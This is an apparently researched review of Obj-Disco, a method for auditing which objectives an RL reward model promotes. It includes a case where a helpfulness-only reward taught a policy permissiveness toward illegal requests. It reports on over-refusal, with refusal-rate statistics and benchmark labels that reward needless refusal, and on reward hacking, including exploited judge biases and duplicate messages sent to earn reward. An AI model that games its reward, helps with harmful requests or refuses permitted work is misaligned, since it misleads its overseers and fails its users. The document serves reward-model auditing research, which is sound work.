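| Q, late | 7 | 1 | 1 | 6 | +1 | 7 |

Before any objective is selected, the best prediction for every answer is the mean reward of 3.5, with an error of 2.60. Flattery alone would reduce the error to 1.63 and detail alone to 0.71, so the first round selects detail. The fitted reward is then 1 + 5 × detail.

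This fit predicts 6 for both late answers, but one scores 5 and the other 7. They are equally detailed, but only the one that scores 7 flatters the user. When the second round adds flattery, the fit becomes 1 + 4 × detail + 2 × flattery, which matches all four rewards and so reduces the error to 0.

The weight on detail drops from 5 to 4 because the first fit attributed part of flattery's effect to detail. If the proposer had not suggested flattery, the audit would have reported only a slightly inflated weight on detail. A large weight on a harmless objective can therefore hide a more harmful one that tends to occur with it.

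The regression also pools answers to different prompts, which can distort its results. Adding a constant to R for every answer to one prompt leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but Obj-Disco will still look for objectives that account for the constant. It may then keep selecting that prompt as badly explained, or choose an objective that describes the topic of high-scoring prompts instead of the behaviour that training promotes. Subtracting each prompt's average from the rewards and the objective scores before fitting would avoid this, but the formulas in the paper don't include this step.

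### Choosing the number of objectives

The auditor sets k, the number of objectives. Chen and colleagues recommend an elbow rule, in which the auditor adds objectives until a new one reduces the error on held-out answers by less than a chosen threshold or repeats an earlier one.

Stopping too late can produce false findings. In one test, the reward consisted of three planted objectives for dialogue: thoroughness, ethics and clarity. Set to find five, Obj-Disco first found close matches for all three, then added empathy towards users and personalised follow-up questions. Chen and colleagues suggest that these two may be related to the planted objectives or narrower versions of them. An auditor who didn't know what had been planted could easily have reported the two additions as hidden objectives.

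### Rebuilding the reward

If the discovered objectives capture the reward, training a new policy on them should give a similar result to training on the original reward. Chen and colleagues tested this with rewards from several sources.

| Reward | Prompts | What it was known to promote |
|---|---|---|
| Average of three LLM-judge scores | Reddit posts to summarise | Thoroughness, clarity, family-friendly language |
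| Average of three LLM-judge scores | HH-RLHF dialogues | Thoroughness, ethics, clarity |
| Reward model trained for the experiment | Alpaca instructions | Friendly, witty and humorous answers |
| Public DeBERTaV3 reward model | Reddit posts and HH-RLHF dialogues | General answer quality |
| Public Skywork reward model (3 billion parameters) | Mathematics, coding, safety and other prompts | General answer quality |

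The policies were Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. The tests with planted objectives used both PPO and GRPO, and the results reported for reward models come from GRPO. Chen and colleagues compared Obj-Disco with two simpler methods. Zero-Shot gives the proposer 25 prompts with their answers and requests all k objectives at once. Iter-Filter generates many candidates, discards those that fail the interpretability or trend test, and repeats until k remain. It does not choose the candidate that best reduces the error.

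Their main measure, Model-Fit, scores both policies' answers with the original reward:

Model-Fit = average reward of the policy trained on the discovered objectives / average reward of the policy trained on the original reward.

Obj-Disco was the only method that consistently exceeded 0.90. Zero-Shot sometimes came close, but its results varied more.

The planted tests were easier than a real audit in one respect, because the proposer's prompt includes three example objectives that are nearly the same as the planted objectives for dialogue. The examples are minimising harmful content, increasing specific detail, and improving clarity and coherence. The comparison between methods is still fair, because all three used essentially the same prompt, but in a real audit the examples would not help the proposer find an unexpected objective. The prompt also gives "Maximize harmful content" as an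 example of direct wording, which might encourage safety-related findings, such as the permissiveness that Obj-Disco found in a helpfulness reward model.

Public reward models have no known hidden objectives to check the results against, but the results are specific enough to be useful. With HH-RLHF prompts, the objectives found for the 3-billion-parameter Skywork model included refusing unethical requests. Those found for the 1-billion-parameter version included giving vague answers on controversial topics and adding disclaimers. Chen and colleagues also note that the larger Skywork model had larger weights than DeBERTaV3 (1.20 for coherence, compared with 0.66 for factual accuracy). That comparison means little if the two reward models use different scales, since doubling every reward would double every weight. Weights are more useful for comparing objectives within one audit, though even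 then they depend on how widely the judge's scores vary.

### What 90% measures

Chen and colleagues summarise these results on the paper's conference page as capturing over 90% of what the original scoring system was incentivising. Model-Fit is a ratio of average rewards, so it depends on where zero lies on the reward scale and doesn't justify that description. The table shows three invented cases in which the discovered objectives recover exactly half of the improvement from training.

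| Starting model | Trained on discovered objectives | Trained on original reward | Model-Fit | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 98 | 99 | 100 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| −4 | −3 | −2 | 1.50 | 0.50 |

The second and third cases add a constant to the rewards in the first. For a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, this constant has no meaning, but it can change a Model-Fit of 0.90 to 0.99 or 1.50. Chen and colleagues don't penalise values above 1 because they take them as a sign of a strong proxy for the original reward. When rewards are negative, however, a value above 1 means the new policy scored worse than the original.

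Nothing in the paper's definition removes the problem. The formula doesn't subtract the starting model's reward, and although some PPO runs normalised scores, they did so during training. The planted rewards do have a meaningful zero, because they average scores between 0 and 1, but the starting model still gets credit for what it could already do. If it averaged 0.60 and full training raised that to 0.75, an untrained model would have a Model-Fit of 0.80. A better measure would be the share of gain recovered:

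(discovered − start) / (original − start).

The comparison with Zero-Shot and Iter-Filter is still valid despite this objection. Within each setting, all methods share the same denominator and starting model, so as long as average rewards are positive, the method with the highest Model-Fit also recovers the most gain. However, we don't know how much of the gain any of them recovered.

Even the corrected measure could miss a minor objective. A policy might earn nearly all the available reward by giving more detail, so leaving out an objective with a small weight would hardly lower its score. In one of the trials that found permissiveness, it had a weight of 0.08, compared with 0.35 for a preference for specific, clear advice. Auditors often care most about objectives like permissiveness, which account for little of the reward but do a lot of harm.

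Model-Fit also changed little when Chen and colleagues replaced linear regression with gradient boosting or a small neural network, or when they showed the proposer 10 or 25 prompts at a time instead of three. Asking for two candidates per batch worked better than asking for one. The similar results may mean the method is robust, but a ratio that starts well above zero would also make real differences look small.

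### What people could recognise

Three studies with workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, tested the results in other ways. One was about the examples that Obj-Disco gives for each objective. A phrase like "enhance completeness" is vague, so the method also selects prompts whose answers illustrate the objective across training. It favours prompts that follow the objective's overall trend and cover different topics.

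Chen and colleagues tested these examples with 20 participants, who saw four prompts with their series of answers and chose which of four objectives described the trend. They were right 39.9% of the time with Obj-Disco's examples and 25.5% with randomly chosen ones, while guessing would give 25%. The examples clearly help, but participants still chose the wrong objective about 60% of the time, even though the model that wrote the wrong options had instructions to make them unrelated to the right one.

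Another study tested whether training on the discovered objectives reproduces the original policy's behaviour, so it is a useful check on Model-Fit. Sixteen participants saw an answer from the original policy and picked the most similar of four other answers.

| Source of the answer | Share of 480 choices |
|---|---|
| Policy trained on Obj-Disco's objectives | 35.6% |
| Policy trained on Zero-Shot's objectives | 27.1% |
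| Starting model | 20.6% |
| Policy trained on Iter-Filter's objectives | 16.7% |

Obj-Disco did best, and its lead over each alternative was statistically significant. Participants still chose the starting model a fifth of the time, which could mean that Obj-Disco reproduced the behaviour only partly. This is hard to judge because the study did not include a second answer from the original policy, which would have shown how often people recognise a perfect match. That rate might be far below 100%. The true uncertainty is also probably larger than reported, because the significance tests appear to treat the 480 choices as independent, although each participant made about 30.

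In the remaining study, 15 participants scored answers on the discovered objectives using the same kind of rubric as the LLM judge. Their scores correlated with the judge's at 0.497, so one set of scores accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the other. Chen and colleagues conclude that their interpretability check partially works. Since the regression uses the judge's scores, a weight on "clarity" is a weight on what GPT-4o-mini scores as clarity. An auditor should read the answers behind an important objective before accepting its name.

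### What the middle of training adds

Comparing the first and last checkpoints shows which behaviours changed, and intermediate checkpoints can help to separate behaviours that changed together. Suppose training makes answers longer during the first 100 steps and more detailed only later. At the end, most answers are both longer and more detailed, so it is hard to tell which feature raised the reward. Answers from the step-100 checkpoint are long but lack the extra detail, so their rewards help to show whether length alone raises the reward.

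Chen and colleagues tested the benefit of intermediate checkpoints by comparing the full method with Obj-Disco-Static, a variant that uses only the starting model and the final checkpoint. When Llama-3.1-8B was trained with GRPO on a planted dialogue reward, the static variant often had a lower Model-Fit than the full version. They also ran each version four times on the helpfulness reward model. The full version reported a misaligned objective in three trials and the static variant in one. The static variant's objectives also tended to overlap more.

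With only eight trials, the difference could be due to chance. If the two versions were equally good and four of the eight trials found something, the full version would do at least this well about 24% of the time. The count also depends on how strictly one reads the objectives. Other trials of the static variant produced "increase explicitness in addressing sensitive topics" and "increase literal compliance with user prompts", and a careful auditor would follow up both.

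The comparison also doesn't isolate the benefit of intermediate checkpoints, because the full version uses four or five answers per prompt and the static version uses only two. If the static version also held out its last checkpoint when fitting weights, it fitted them only to the starting model's answers. A fairer test would sample more answers from the static version's two checkpoints until both versions had the same number. The argument for intermediate checkpoints is plausible, but experiments so far support it only weakly.

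The spacing of checkpoints may also matter. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies against LLM judges with planted biases. When a judge favoured certain words or self-praise, the policy started to exploit the bias after a particular training step. From then on, the biased reward kept rising while an unbiased score fell or levelled off. Widely spaced checkpoints could show the result of such a change but not when it began. None of the four curves in Obj-Disco's trend test describes a sudden late rise, although the test's loose threshold might still accept one.

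In two other settings, the policy never exploited the planted bias, probably because it produced the favoured behaviour too rarely for training to reinforce it. Checkpoints from such a run cannot reveal the bias, although a longer run or a different starting model might.

### Earlier methods and the proposer's blind spots

Obj-Disco is one of several methods in which one language model proposes descriptions of a body of text and others check them. The most similar is *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024), which describes how two models' answers to the same prompts differ. GPT-4o proposes axes such as "formal to friendly", and two LLM judges compare each pair of answers on each axis. Each judge sees every pair in both orders, and a verdict that changes with the order counts as a tie. VibeCheck discards an axis if the judges hardly agree on it or if it barely separates the models.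 It then looks for new axes in the pairs that the existing axes misclassify, much as Obj-Disco looks for new objectives where the residuals are large.

In comparisons of Llama-3-70B with other models, VibeCheck's axes identified which model had written an answer 80% of the time and predicted which answer people preferred 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Many differences between models evidently had little to do with what people liked. Obj-Disco also uses the reward, so it can favour differences that predict the score, and it compares versions of a single model instead of two unrelated models. Selecting prompts by residual also seems to help. In the helpfulness case, it found misaligned objectives more often than random selection did, although the difference narrowly missed the usual significance threshold (p = 0.051).

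Dunlap and colleagues compared VibeCheck's findings with ten differences that human annotators had identified between answers by people and by GPT-3.5. VibeCheck found most of them but missed that GPT may invent facts and that it sticks to the literal question. The researchers attribute this to the proposer, another GPT model with similar weaknesses. Obj-Disco probably has the same problem. A proposer that flatters users may miss flattery in the answers it reads, so auditors have reason to repeat the search with proposers from different developers.

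Language models can also be poor at testing their own ideas. In *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026), eleven models tried to discover a hidden rule about three numbers by proposing examples and learning whether each one fitted. They often chose examples that would confirm their current guess. Telling them to consider opposites or alternatives raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. Obj-Disco is less exposed to this problem because the proposer doesn't choose the tests or decide whether its suggestion was right. An auditor who lets a language model design the follow-up experiments should explicitly tell it to look for counterexamples.

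### Costs and access

Most of the cost of Obj-Disco comes from the judge. Twenty-five prompts in batches of three yield up to 18 candidates per round. If the auditor scores each candidate on 100 prompts and five checkpoints, one round takes 9,000 judgements. Chen and colleagues say the method is feasible only with relatively inexpensive proposers and judges, but a cheap judge also introduces errors. They add that the two thresholds may need careful tuning.

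Results also differ between runs because the proposer's suggestions are partly random. In four runs on the helpfulness reward model, some version of "give more specific or detailed answers" appeared every time, but the other objectives varied. Finding no harmful objective in a single run is weak evidence that a reward is harmless, so an auditor should repeat the search and report how often each objective appears.

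Most outsiders can't use this method because it requires checkpoints, and developers of closed models rarely share those or the reward signal. Storage can be a burden for the developers of very large models. At two bytes per parameter, each checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model takes about 2 terabytes. A large company can manage that, but it has to plan ahead because unsaved checkpoints can't be recovered later.

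### Larger runs

Reinforcement learning already generates many answers, called *rollouts*, during training, and a developer that saves them can study a run without reloading old checkpoints. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 6,400 rollouts from two GRPO runs in which Qwen3-235B learned to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and conquest. With 235 billion parameters, the model is much larger than those in the Obj-Disco experiments.

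Yan and colleagues fed the transcripts to a different model, Google's Gemma, and used a sparse autoencoder to find features that became more or less active as training progressed. A language model then grouped related features into hypotheses, such as "adopting a Napoleon persona". For comparison, they also had language models summarise the transcripts and propose hypotheses directly, a method closer to Obj-Disco's.

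The hypotheses were tested by asking LLM judges which of two 250-token excerpts came from later in training. The judges' accuracy improved significantly with 90% of the grouped-feature hypotheses, 45% of the single-feature ones and 21% of the summary-based ones. Such short excerpts put hypotheses about strategy over a whole game at a disadvantage. But three Diplomacy experts had rated the summary-based hypotheses the most helpful, so even with this limitation, the result is a reason to be wary of judging objectives by how sensible they sound.

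A second study, with 32 volunteers, had mixed results. One hypothesis improved people's accuracy by 52 percentage points, while another reduced it by 28. Each hypothesis received only about 15 responses, so the individual figures are uncertain.

The Diplomacy runs also show that a behaviour can increase during training without being rewarded. The reward included 0.02 points per message in some phases of the game, and the policy learned to send duplicate messages. It also began to write duplicate diary entries, which earned no points. Yan and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking spilling over into a similar action. If both kinds of duplicate became common together, a regression like Obj-Disco's could wrongly attribute the reward to the diary entries. Comparing the rewards for a counterfactual pair that differs only in a duplicate diary entry would show whether the entry affects the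 reward.

They also compared the successful run with one that stopped improving. The features distinguished the two runs from step 6, three steps before their rewards diverged. The runs differed in a single feature, the correct use of a tool for ending a phase of the game. This diagnosis is useful, but it required comparing both runs, so developers can't yet use it to detect the problem early in a single run.

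*OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) tracked behaviour over about 64,000 rollouts and compared the model before and after training, with GPT-5 judging 30 pairs of transcripts per run. The model's thinking grew from 30 to 65 tokens per transcript. On 100 held-out programming tasks, the trained model solved 18 that it had previously failed and newly failed only one. This supports the paper's conclusion that training had improved the model's abilities and not just taught it to exploit the reward. Obj-Disco has no comparable step, so an auditor who finds "more detail" would need separate tests to learn whether the added detail is any good.

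Checkpoints also hold information that no transcript contains. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) compared the main direction in which training had changed the weights by checkpoint 20 with the direction at checkpoint 80. In a clean run, the similarity was around 0.8 in nearly all parts of the network. In a run where the model exploited its reward, it was roughly 0.2 lower. An auditor might use a difference like this to decide which run to examine more closely, but it doesn't identify the behaviour.

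*SimHack* (2026) tries to predict, before the main run begins, when reward hacking will become detectable. It learns from a few reference runs how each prompt's shares of correct, hacking and other answers change, then simulates new training recipes. A developer must define the categories first but could use any set of behaviours, including objectives that Obj-Disco found in an earlier run.

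## A worked audit: a helpfulness reward that taught permissiveness

Chen and colleagues also ran Obj-Disco on a small public reward model whose training data covered helpfulness but not harm. This model is a useful test because earlier research gives a good idea of what an audit should find, even though nobody planted an objective in it.

### The training run

The case relies on HH-RLHF, a collection of preference data from the AI company Anthropic. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes the two parts of the dataset. For the helpfulness part, crowdworkers asked a model for help with ordinary tasks and chose the more helpful of two answers. For the harmlessness part, they tried to provoke bad answers, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and marked the more harmful one. The first batch held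 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons.

The reward model is a version of GPT-2 large with about 0.8 billion parameters. Ray2333 published it on the model-sharing site Hugging Face as *gpt2 large helpful reward model* and reports training it only on the helpfulness part of the data. It agrees with the human choice in 72.6% of test comparisons.

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on HH-RLHF and then trained it with GRPO against this reward model. The GRPO prompts came from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and were written by people to provoke harmful answers, but the reward model had been trained without any labels for harm.

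One audit explained the reward with three objectives:

| Objective | Weight |
|---|---|
| Enhance specificity and clarity in practical advice responses | 0.35 |
| Increase response length and verbosity | 0.27 |
| Increase permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts | 0.08 |

The researchers read samples from the final checkpoint to confirm that it showed the misaligned behaviours. They don't report how often the policy refused harmful requests before and after training, so the size of the change is unknown.

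### What a weight of 0.08 means

The weight is the predicted increase in reward when an answer's permissiveness score rises from 0 to 1 and its other two scores stay the same. A rise from 0.2 to 0.7 would add 0.04 points to the predicted reward. Under GRPO, even a gap this small can steer an update when the answers' rewards otherwise differ little.

The weight also understates how strongly the reward favours helping with a harmful request, because the other scores change too. A one-line refusal is short and contains no practical advice. Suppose a refusal scores 0.1 on all three objectives, while an answer that helps scores 0.8 for specificity, 0.7 for length and 0.8 for permissiveness. These scores are invented, but the weights are real. The predicted gap in reward is

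0.35 × 0.7 + 0.27 × 0.6 + 0.08 × 0.7 ≈ 0.46.

Permissiveness contributes only 0.056 of this, about an eighth. The rest comes from two objectives that look harmless on their own.

Another audit of the same case supports this reading. It found the objective "increase detail and elaboration in illegal activity descriptions", with a weight of 0.52. Because this objective combines detail with illegality, it can receive weight that the other audit split among several objectives. An auditor who ignored every weight below 0.10 would have acted on this audit and dismissed the other, although both point to much the same problem.

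Even a large weight would not measure danger, which depends on what the answers contain. "Discussing illegal acts" could mean explaining how a famous fraud worked or helping someone commit one. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) measured compliance and harmfulness separately as models were fine-tuned on a set of ordinary instructions. Compliance rates were generally higher than harmfulness rates, so some answers must have complied without being harmful. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the two measures often moved in opposite directions, and between the first and fifth passes through the data, harmfulness fell while compliance rose overall.

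A model may also try to help with something harmful and fail. In *RSI Arena* (2026), ten AI agents each trained a language model. The base model refused 61% of harmful requests and scored 16.9 on StrongREJECT, a test of how much useful help a model gives with such requests. The model that the Gemini agent trained refused almost as many, 54%, but scored 43.6. When the base model did answer, its answers were seldom useful. A more capable model can give more useful help, so a permissive habit that does little harm in a 4-billion-parameter model could do much more in a larger one.

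### Thirty-four audits of one reward

To test how reliably Obj-Disco detects such problems, Chen and colleagues ran 34 trials and used an LLM judge, GPT-4.1-mini, to decide whether each discovered objective was misaligned. They did the same for Zero-Shot and Iter-Filter, the two simpler methods from their other experiments, and for three other alternatives. Limited-Zero-Shot gives the proposer 3 prompts instead of 25. Fixed-3 and Fixed-15 work like Obj-Disco but choose from 3 or 15 ready-made objectives instead of proposing new ones.

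| Method | Trials with a misaligned objective | Share of 34 | p-value for the difference from Obj-Disco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obj-Disco | 20 | 58.8% | |
| Fixed-15 | 15 | 44.1% | 0.33 |
| Fixed-3 | 8 | 23.5% | 0.006 |
| Iter-Filter | 7 | 20.6% | 0.003 |
| Limited-Zero-Shot | 2 | 5.9% | below 0.001 |
| Zero-Shot | 0 | 0% | below 0.001 |

Zero-Shot found nothing, although its Model-Fit sometimes came close to Obj-Disco's in other experiments. Obj-Disco's advantage over Fixed-15 is much less certain. By a standard calculation, the true difference could be anywhere from 9 percentage points in favour of Fixed-15 to 38 in favour of Obj-Disco. According to the appendix, a language model wrote the list that Fixed-15 uses, although Chen and colleagues argue that Fixed-15 needs a manually curated list and Obj-Disco does not. The model suggested two objectives for each batch of three prompts, and the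 researchers kept those that passed the interpretability and trend tests until they had 20. Published examples include "increase normalization and casual framing of unethical behavior". The experiment therefore compares two ways of using a language model's suggestions, and it doesn't show how well a list from a human safety expert would do. An auditor who already suspects permissiveness can add it to Obj-Disco's candidates.

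The figure of 58.8% also counts any misaligned objective, not only permissiveness. The judge's categories included misinformation, discrimination and flattery. Four published trials show how much the findings varied:

| Trial | Objectives other than detail, specificity and length | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Increase permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts | 0.08 |
| 2 | Increase provision of explicit personal or sensitive details | 0.11 |
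| 3 | Amplify biased and prejudiced language usage | 0.10 |
| 3 | Reduce explicit endorsement of illegal or harmful activities | 0.03 |
| 4 | Maximize repetition and verbosity in refusals or disclaimers | 0.03 |

Only one of the four mentions permissiveness, and trial 3 includes an objective that seems to point the other way. All the findings could be true, since a policy might endorse crimes less often while discussing them more freely. But an auditor who ran the search once could have reported a problem with crime, privacy or prejudice, or hardly any problem at all, depending on luck.

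The judge's instructions also affect the count. They include "increase permissiveness in discussing illegal acts" as an example of misalignment, which is almost word for word the main finding, so the judge's verdict on that objective adds little independent support. Under the same instructions, the judge must treat ambiguous objectives as aligned, which lowers the count. In one trial of an Obj-Disco variant that selected prompts at random, "increase factual specificity about poisons" had a weight of 0.23, and Chen and colleagues did not count it as misaligned. A careful auditor would at least read the answers behind that objective.

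### How often to repeat an audit

At a detection rate of 58.8%, a single audit misses the problem 41% of the time. If audits are independent, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.412 raised to the number of audits, so three audits all miss it about 7% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is 42.3% to 75.4%, and the table includes the lower bound for comparison.

| Number of audits | Chance that all miss, at 58.8% detection | Chance that all miss, at 42.3% detection | Chance of a false alarm, if each audit has a 5% chance |
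|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 58% | 5% |
| 3 | 7% | 19% | 14% |
| 4 | 3% | 11% | 19% |
| 6 | 0.5% | 4% | 26% |

To keep the chance of a miss below 5%, an auditor would need four audits at the estimated rate and six at the lower one. The last column is hypothetical, because Chen and colleagues report no false-alarm rate for a reward known to be clean. That rate matters because an auditor who repeats the search often enough will eventually find something alarming in almost any reward. A single alarming objective is therefore a reason to test the reward model directly, but it doesn't establish that the model is flawed.

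These rates measure how often a trial found at least one misaligned objective, for one reward model and one training set-up. The rate for permissiveness alone must be lower unless every successful trial found it. If it were 25%, as in the four published trials, three audits would all miss it 42% of the time. Chen and colleagues don't say whether they retrained the policy for each trial. If they repeated only the search, the rates don't include variation between training runs.

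Repetition can't help with a behaviour that the proposer never notices, so at least some of the later runs should use a different proposer.

### Replacing the objective

Chen and colleagues then tried to remove the problem. They started from the audit that had identified three objectives: detailed descriptions of illegal activity (with a weight of 0.52), relevant, factual information (0.24) and directness (0.06). They replaced the first with "reduce facilitation of illegal or harmful advice" and retrained the model with GRPO on the revised set. Ten new audits found no misaligned objective. In the published example, the new objectives were explanatory depth (0.18), factual correctness and avoidance of private information (0.39), and less offensive or harmful language (0.31).

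Luck is a poor explanation for this result. If each audit still had a 58.8% chance of finding a misaligned objective, the probability of ten misses in a row would be 0.412¹⁰, or about 1 in 7,000. Even at the lower rate of 42.3%, it would be about 1 in 240.

However, the revised objectives replaced the GPT-2 reward model as the source of the reward during retraining. The new audits therefore examined a reward that the researchers had largely written themselves and that discouraged harmful advice. These audits should come back clean if Obj-Disco works, but a clean result doesn't show whether anyone could repair the original reward model.

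The experiment is perhaps more valuable as a rough test for false alarms, since none of the ten audits of a deliberately corrected reward raised one. With only ten audits, though, a false-alarm rate of up to about 26% would still be consistent with the result at 95% confidence. The corrected reward is also an easy case because it actively discourages harm, and a neutral reward might produce more false alarms.

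Chen and colleagues don't report how the retrained model answered harmful requests or whether it began to refuse harmless ones, so we can't tell whether it behaves better. It may also have lost useful behaviour that the original reward model promoted but the three objectives didn't describe. A stronger experiment would retrain a second model on the unrevised objectives, then compare both models' answers to harmful and harmless requests. If audits found the harmful objective only in the second model, the replacement would clearly be the cause of that difference.

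### A faulty reward model or missing labels

The reward model seems to have learned the preference in its labels. Bai and colleagues found that preference models (their term for reward models) trained mainly on helpfulness or mainly on harmlessness did "much worse than chance" on the other quality. A model that had learned nothing about harm would pick the less harmful answer about half the time, so a helpfulness model that does much worse must systematically prefer the more harmful one. This is presumably because a helpful answer to a harmful request is usually more harmful than a refusal. It was also far easier to elicit harmful answers from policies trained only for helpfulness than from policies trained for both.

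Some developers produce such policies on purpose. For *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic trained assistants only to be helpful, as a starting point for a new method of making them harmless. The paper reports that earlier policies trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were significantly more harmless than the helpful-only ones. The permissiveness that Obj-Disco found was therefore predictable from work published four years earlier.

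Ray2333 also publishes a matching model, *gpt2 large harmless reward model*, that could have balanced the helpfulness model, and reports training it on the harmlessness part of the data, with an accuracy of 73.7%. Ray2333 notes that a research project had used the helpfulness model for alignment with several objectives, especially harmlessness and helpfulness. Using the helpfulness model alone on prompts written to provoke harm removes that balance. If a company had done this in earnest, its mistake would have been the choice of reward, and reading the model card might have prevented it.

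Permissiveness still counts as a hidden objective, but this case is closer to a test with a known answer than to an unexpected discovery. It is therefore better evidence that Obj-Disco can detect a real problem than that it can find surprising ones.

Leaving safety out of the instructions does not always lead to permissiveness. The task in *RSI Arena* didn't mention safety either, and the agents' models differed widely in how they handled harmful requests. The models that the Gemini, Grok and Muse agents trained gave more useful help with these requests than the base model did, and refused only 54% to 64% of them, compared with 99% for NVIDIA's own instruction-trained model. The other seven gave less help than the base model, scoring 12.2 or lower on StrongREJECT against its 16.9. The training data's incidental effect on refusals probably matters more than whether anyone mentioned safety.

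Using a GPT-2 reward model to score a Qwen policy may also have contributed. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2* that policies can do significantly worse when the reward model comes from a different model family. Nobody has tested whether the mismatch made permissiveness worse here.

### Three other reward models

Chen and colleagues also compared three public reward models meant to measure general answer quality. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO on HH-RLHF prompts each time, so only the reward model changed. The safety-related objectives were quite different across the three.

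| Reward model | Objective | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTaV3 | Reduce explicit and inappropriate content generation | 0.48 |
| Skywork, 3 billion parameters | Avoid engaging with or clarifying harmful or sensitive queries | 0.37 |
| Skywork, 3 billion parameters | Enhance refusal and caution in response to unethical requests | 0.12 |
| Skywork, 1 billion parameters | Increase cautious ambiguity when addressing controversial topics | 0.37 |
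| Skywork, 1 billion parameters | Enhance inclusion of safety and ethical disclaimers | 0.29 |

The researchers describe these as content filtering, active refusal and hedging. The distinction matters when someone asks for help with a crime. A policy trained on DeBERTaV3 might help in clean language, since none of that reward model's reported objectives rewards refusal. The larger Skywork model would reward a refusal, and the smaller one might reward a vague answer with a warning.

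Some of these differences may be due to chance, since each reward model had only three trials and four trials on the helpfulness model had produced four different sets of concerns. Chen and colleagues suggest that the smaller Skywork model teaches hedging because of its size, which is possible, but one pair of models can't establish it. They also don't report running the misalignment judge on these nine trials, which would have shown, with little extra work, how often it flags general-purpose reward models.

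### How reward models score refusals

Benchmarks are a more direct way to check how a reward model scores refusals, and they don't require training a policy. The safety part of RewardBench 2 contains 450 prompts. For each one, Malik and colleagues provide four answers, three that comply and one that doesn't, and the reward model has to score the non-compliant answer highest. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The 21 leading models they list, some of which are LLM judges, scored between 88.1% and 96.9%. The 3-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 93.1%, which fits the active refusal that Obj-Disco found.

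Most strong reward models thus score a refusal higher when a request is clearly harmful. But a model at 93.1% still gives the highest score to an answer that complies on about one prompt in 14, and reinforcement learning would push a policy towards such answers on similar prompts if the policy produced them.

A reward model could also score very well on this test by always preferring refusals, since the right answer is nearly always the one that declines. Two older benchmarks avoid this by including both prompts that should be answered and prompts that should be refused. *RewardBench* (2024) includes safe prompts that contain alarming words. *RM-Bench* (2024) pairs safe questions, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, with harmful ones, such as how to make a bomb. An auditor should look at the scores for the two kinds of prompt separately, because an average can hide a bad score on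 one of them.

Benchmark labels can encourage unnecessary refusals. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flagged six items in the safety part of RewardBench 2. In one, the user asks for a script for an episode of *Game of Thrones*. The answer labeled correct refuses on copyright grounds, while one of the answers labeled wrong offers a short piece of fan fiction. Six items out of 450 hardly change a model's score, but training on data with similar labels would teach models to refuse harmless requests.

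### Too much refusal

Bai and colleagues ran into this opposite failure early in their project. Many of their policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had optimised harmlessness too much and helpfulness too little.

The researchers trace the problem partly to how they collected the data. A policy can score very well on a harmful request with a bare "I can't answer that", which is easy to learn. Crowdworkers had marked the more harmful answer and continued the conversation from there, so models could learn from the data what to avoid, but it contained few examples of an excellent reply. The researchers would have liked a model that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps talks the user out of it. They partly solved the problem by including more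 helpfulness prompts in the reinforcement learning.

*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) tested 21 models and found that they refused between 0.26% and 40.70% of harmless requests. Llama-3-8B complied with only 0.30% of harmful requests but refused 11.12% of harmless ones. Across the models, the two rates had almost no correlation (−0.03), which suggests that developers can reduce one failure without making the other worse. With only 21 models, though, the true correlation could be moderate in either direction, and several models complied with so few harmful requests that there was little variation to explain. *RSI Arena* reports that one model had the lowest risk on FORTRESS, another safety test, but refused 22.8% of harmless prompts, compared with 2.4% for NVIDIA's model.

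The misalignment judge in the permissiveness case was not designed to catch excessive refusal. None of its seven categories covers it, and its instructions treat objectives that discourage harm as aligned. The judge would probably have rated the smaller Skywork model's preference for vague answers on controversial topics as aligned. It could also have found no misalignment in the retrained Qwen model even if that model had started refusing half of all ordinary questions. Auditors can fix this by adding excessive refusal to the judge's categories and including prompts that sound alarming but are harmless, to test whether the policy refuses them.

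## Testing the reward model directly

The answers in a refusal benchmark usually differ in several ways, so a reward model's choices between them don't show which feature it responds to. An auditor who can score any text can run a more precise test by changing one feature of an answer and scoring it again. This test requires no checkpoints or trained policy, so a developer can run it before reinforcement learning starts.

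### Changing one feature at a time

To test whether a reward model favours flattery, an auditor can ask a language model to add flattery to an answer and change nothing else, which produces a counterfactual pair. Over many such pairs, the effect of the feature is

effect = average of [R(x, y with the feature) − R(x, y without it)].

The result depends on which answers the auditor edits. Answers that already contain a safety warning mostly concern risky topics, where deleting the warning may lower the score a lot. Adding a warning to a cake recipe may not change the score, or may even lower it. The effect of adding a feature is therefore worth reporting separately from the effect of removing it.

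Detecting a small effect takes many pairs. If the change in score varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 1 point, about 780 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.1 points at the usual 5% significance level. The auditor needs about 4,900 pairs to have the same chance of detecting an effect of 0.04, the gap that steered a GRPO update in the earlier example.

### Why one rewrite misleads

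A language model asked to change one feature of a text usually changes others too. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, whatever feature it is asked to change. If a reward model penalizes typos, the correction raises the score, and the auditor wrongly attributes the rise to the feature under test.

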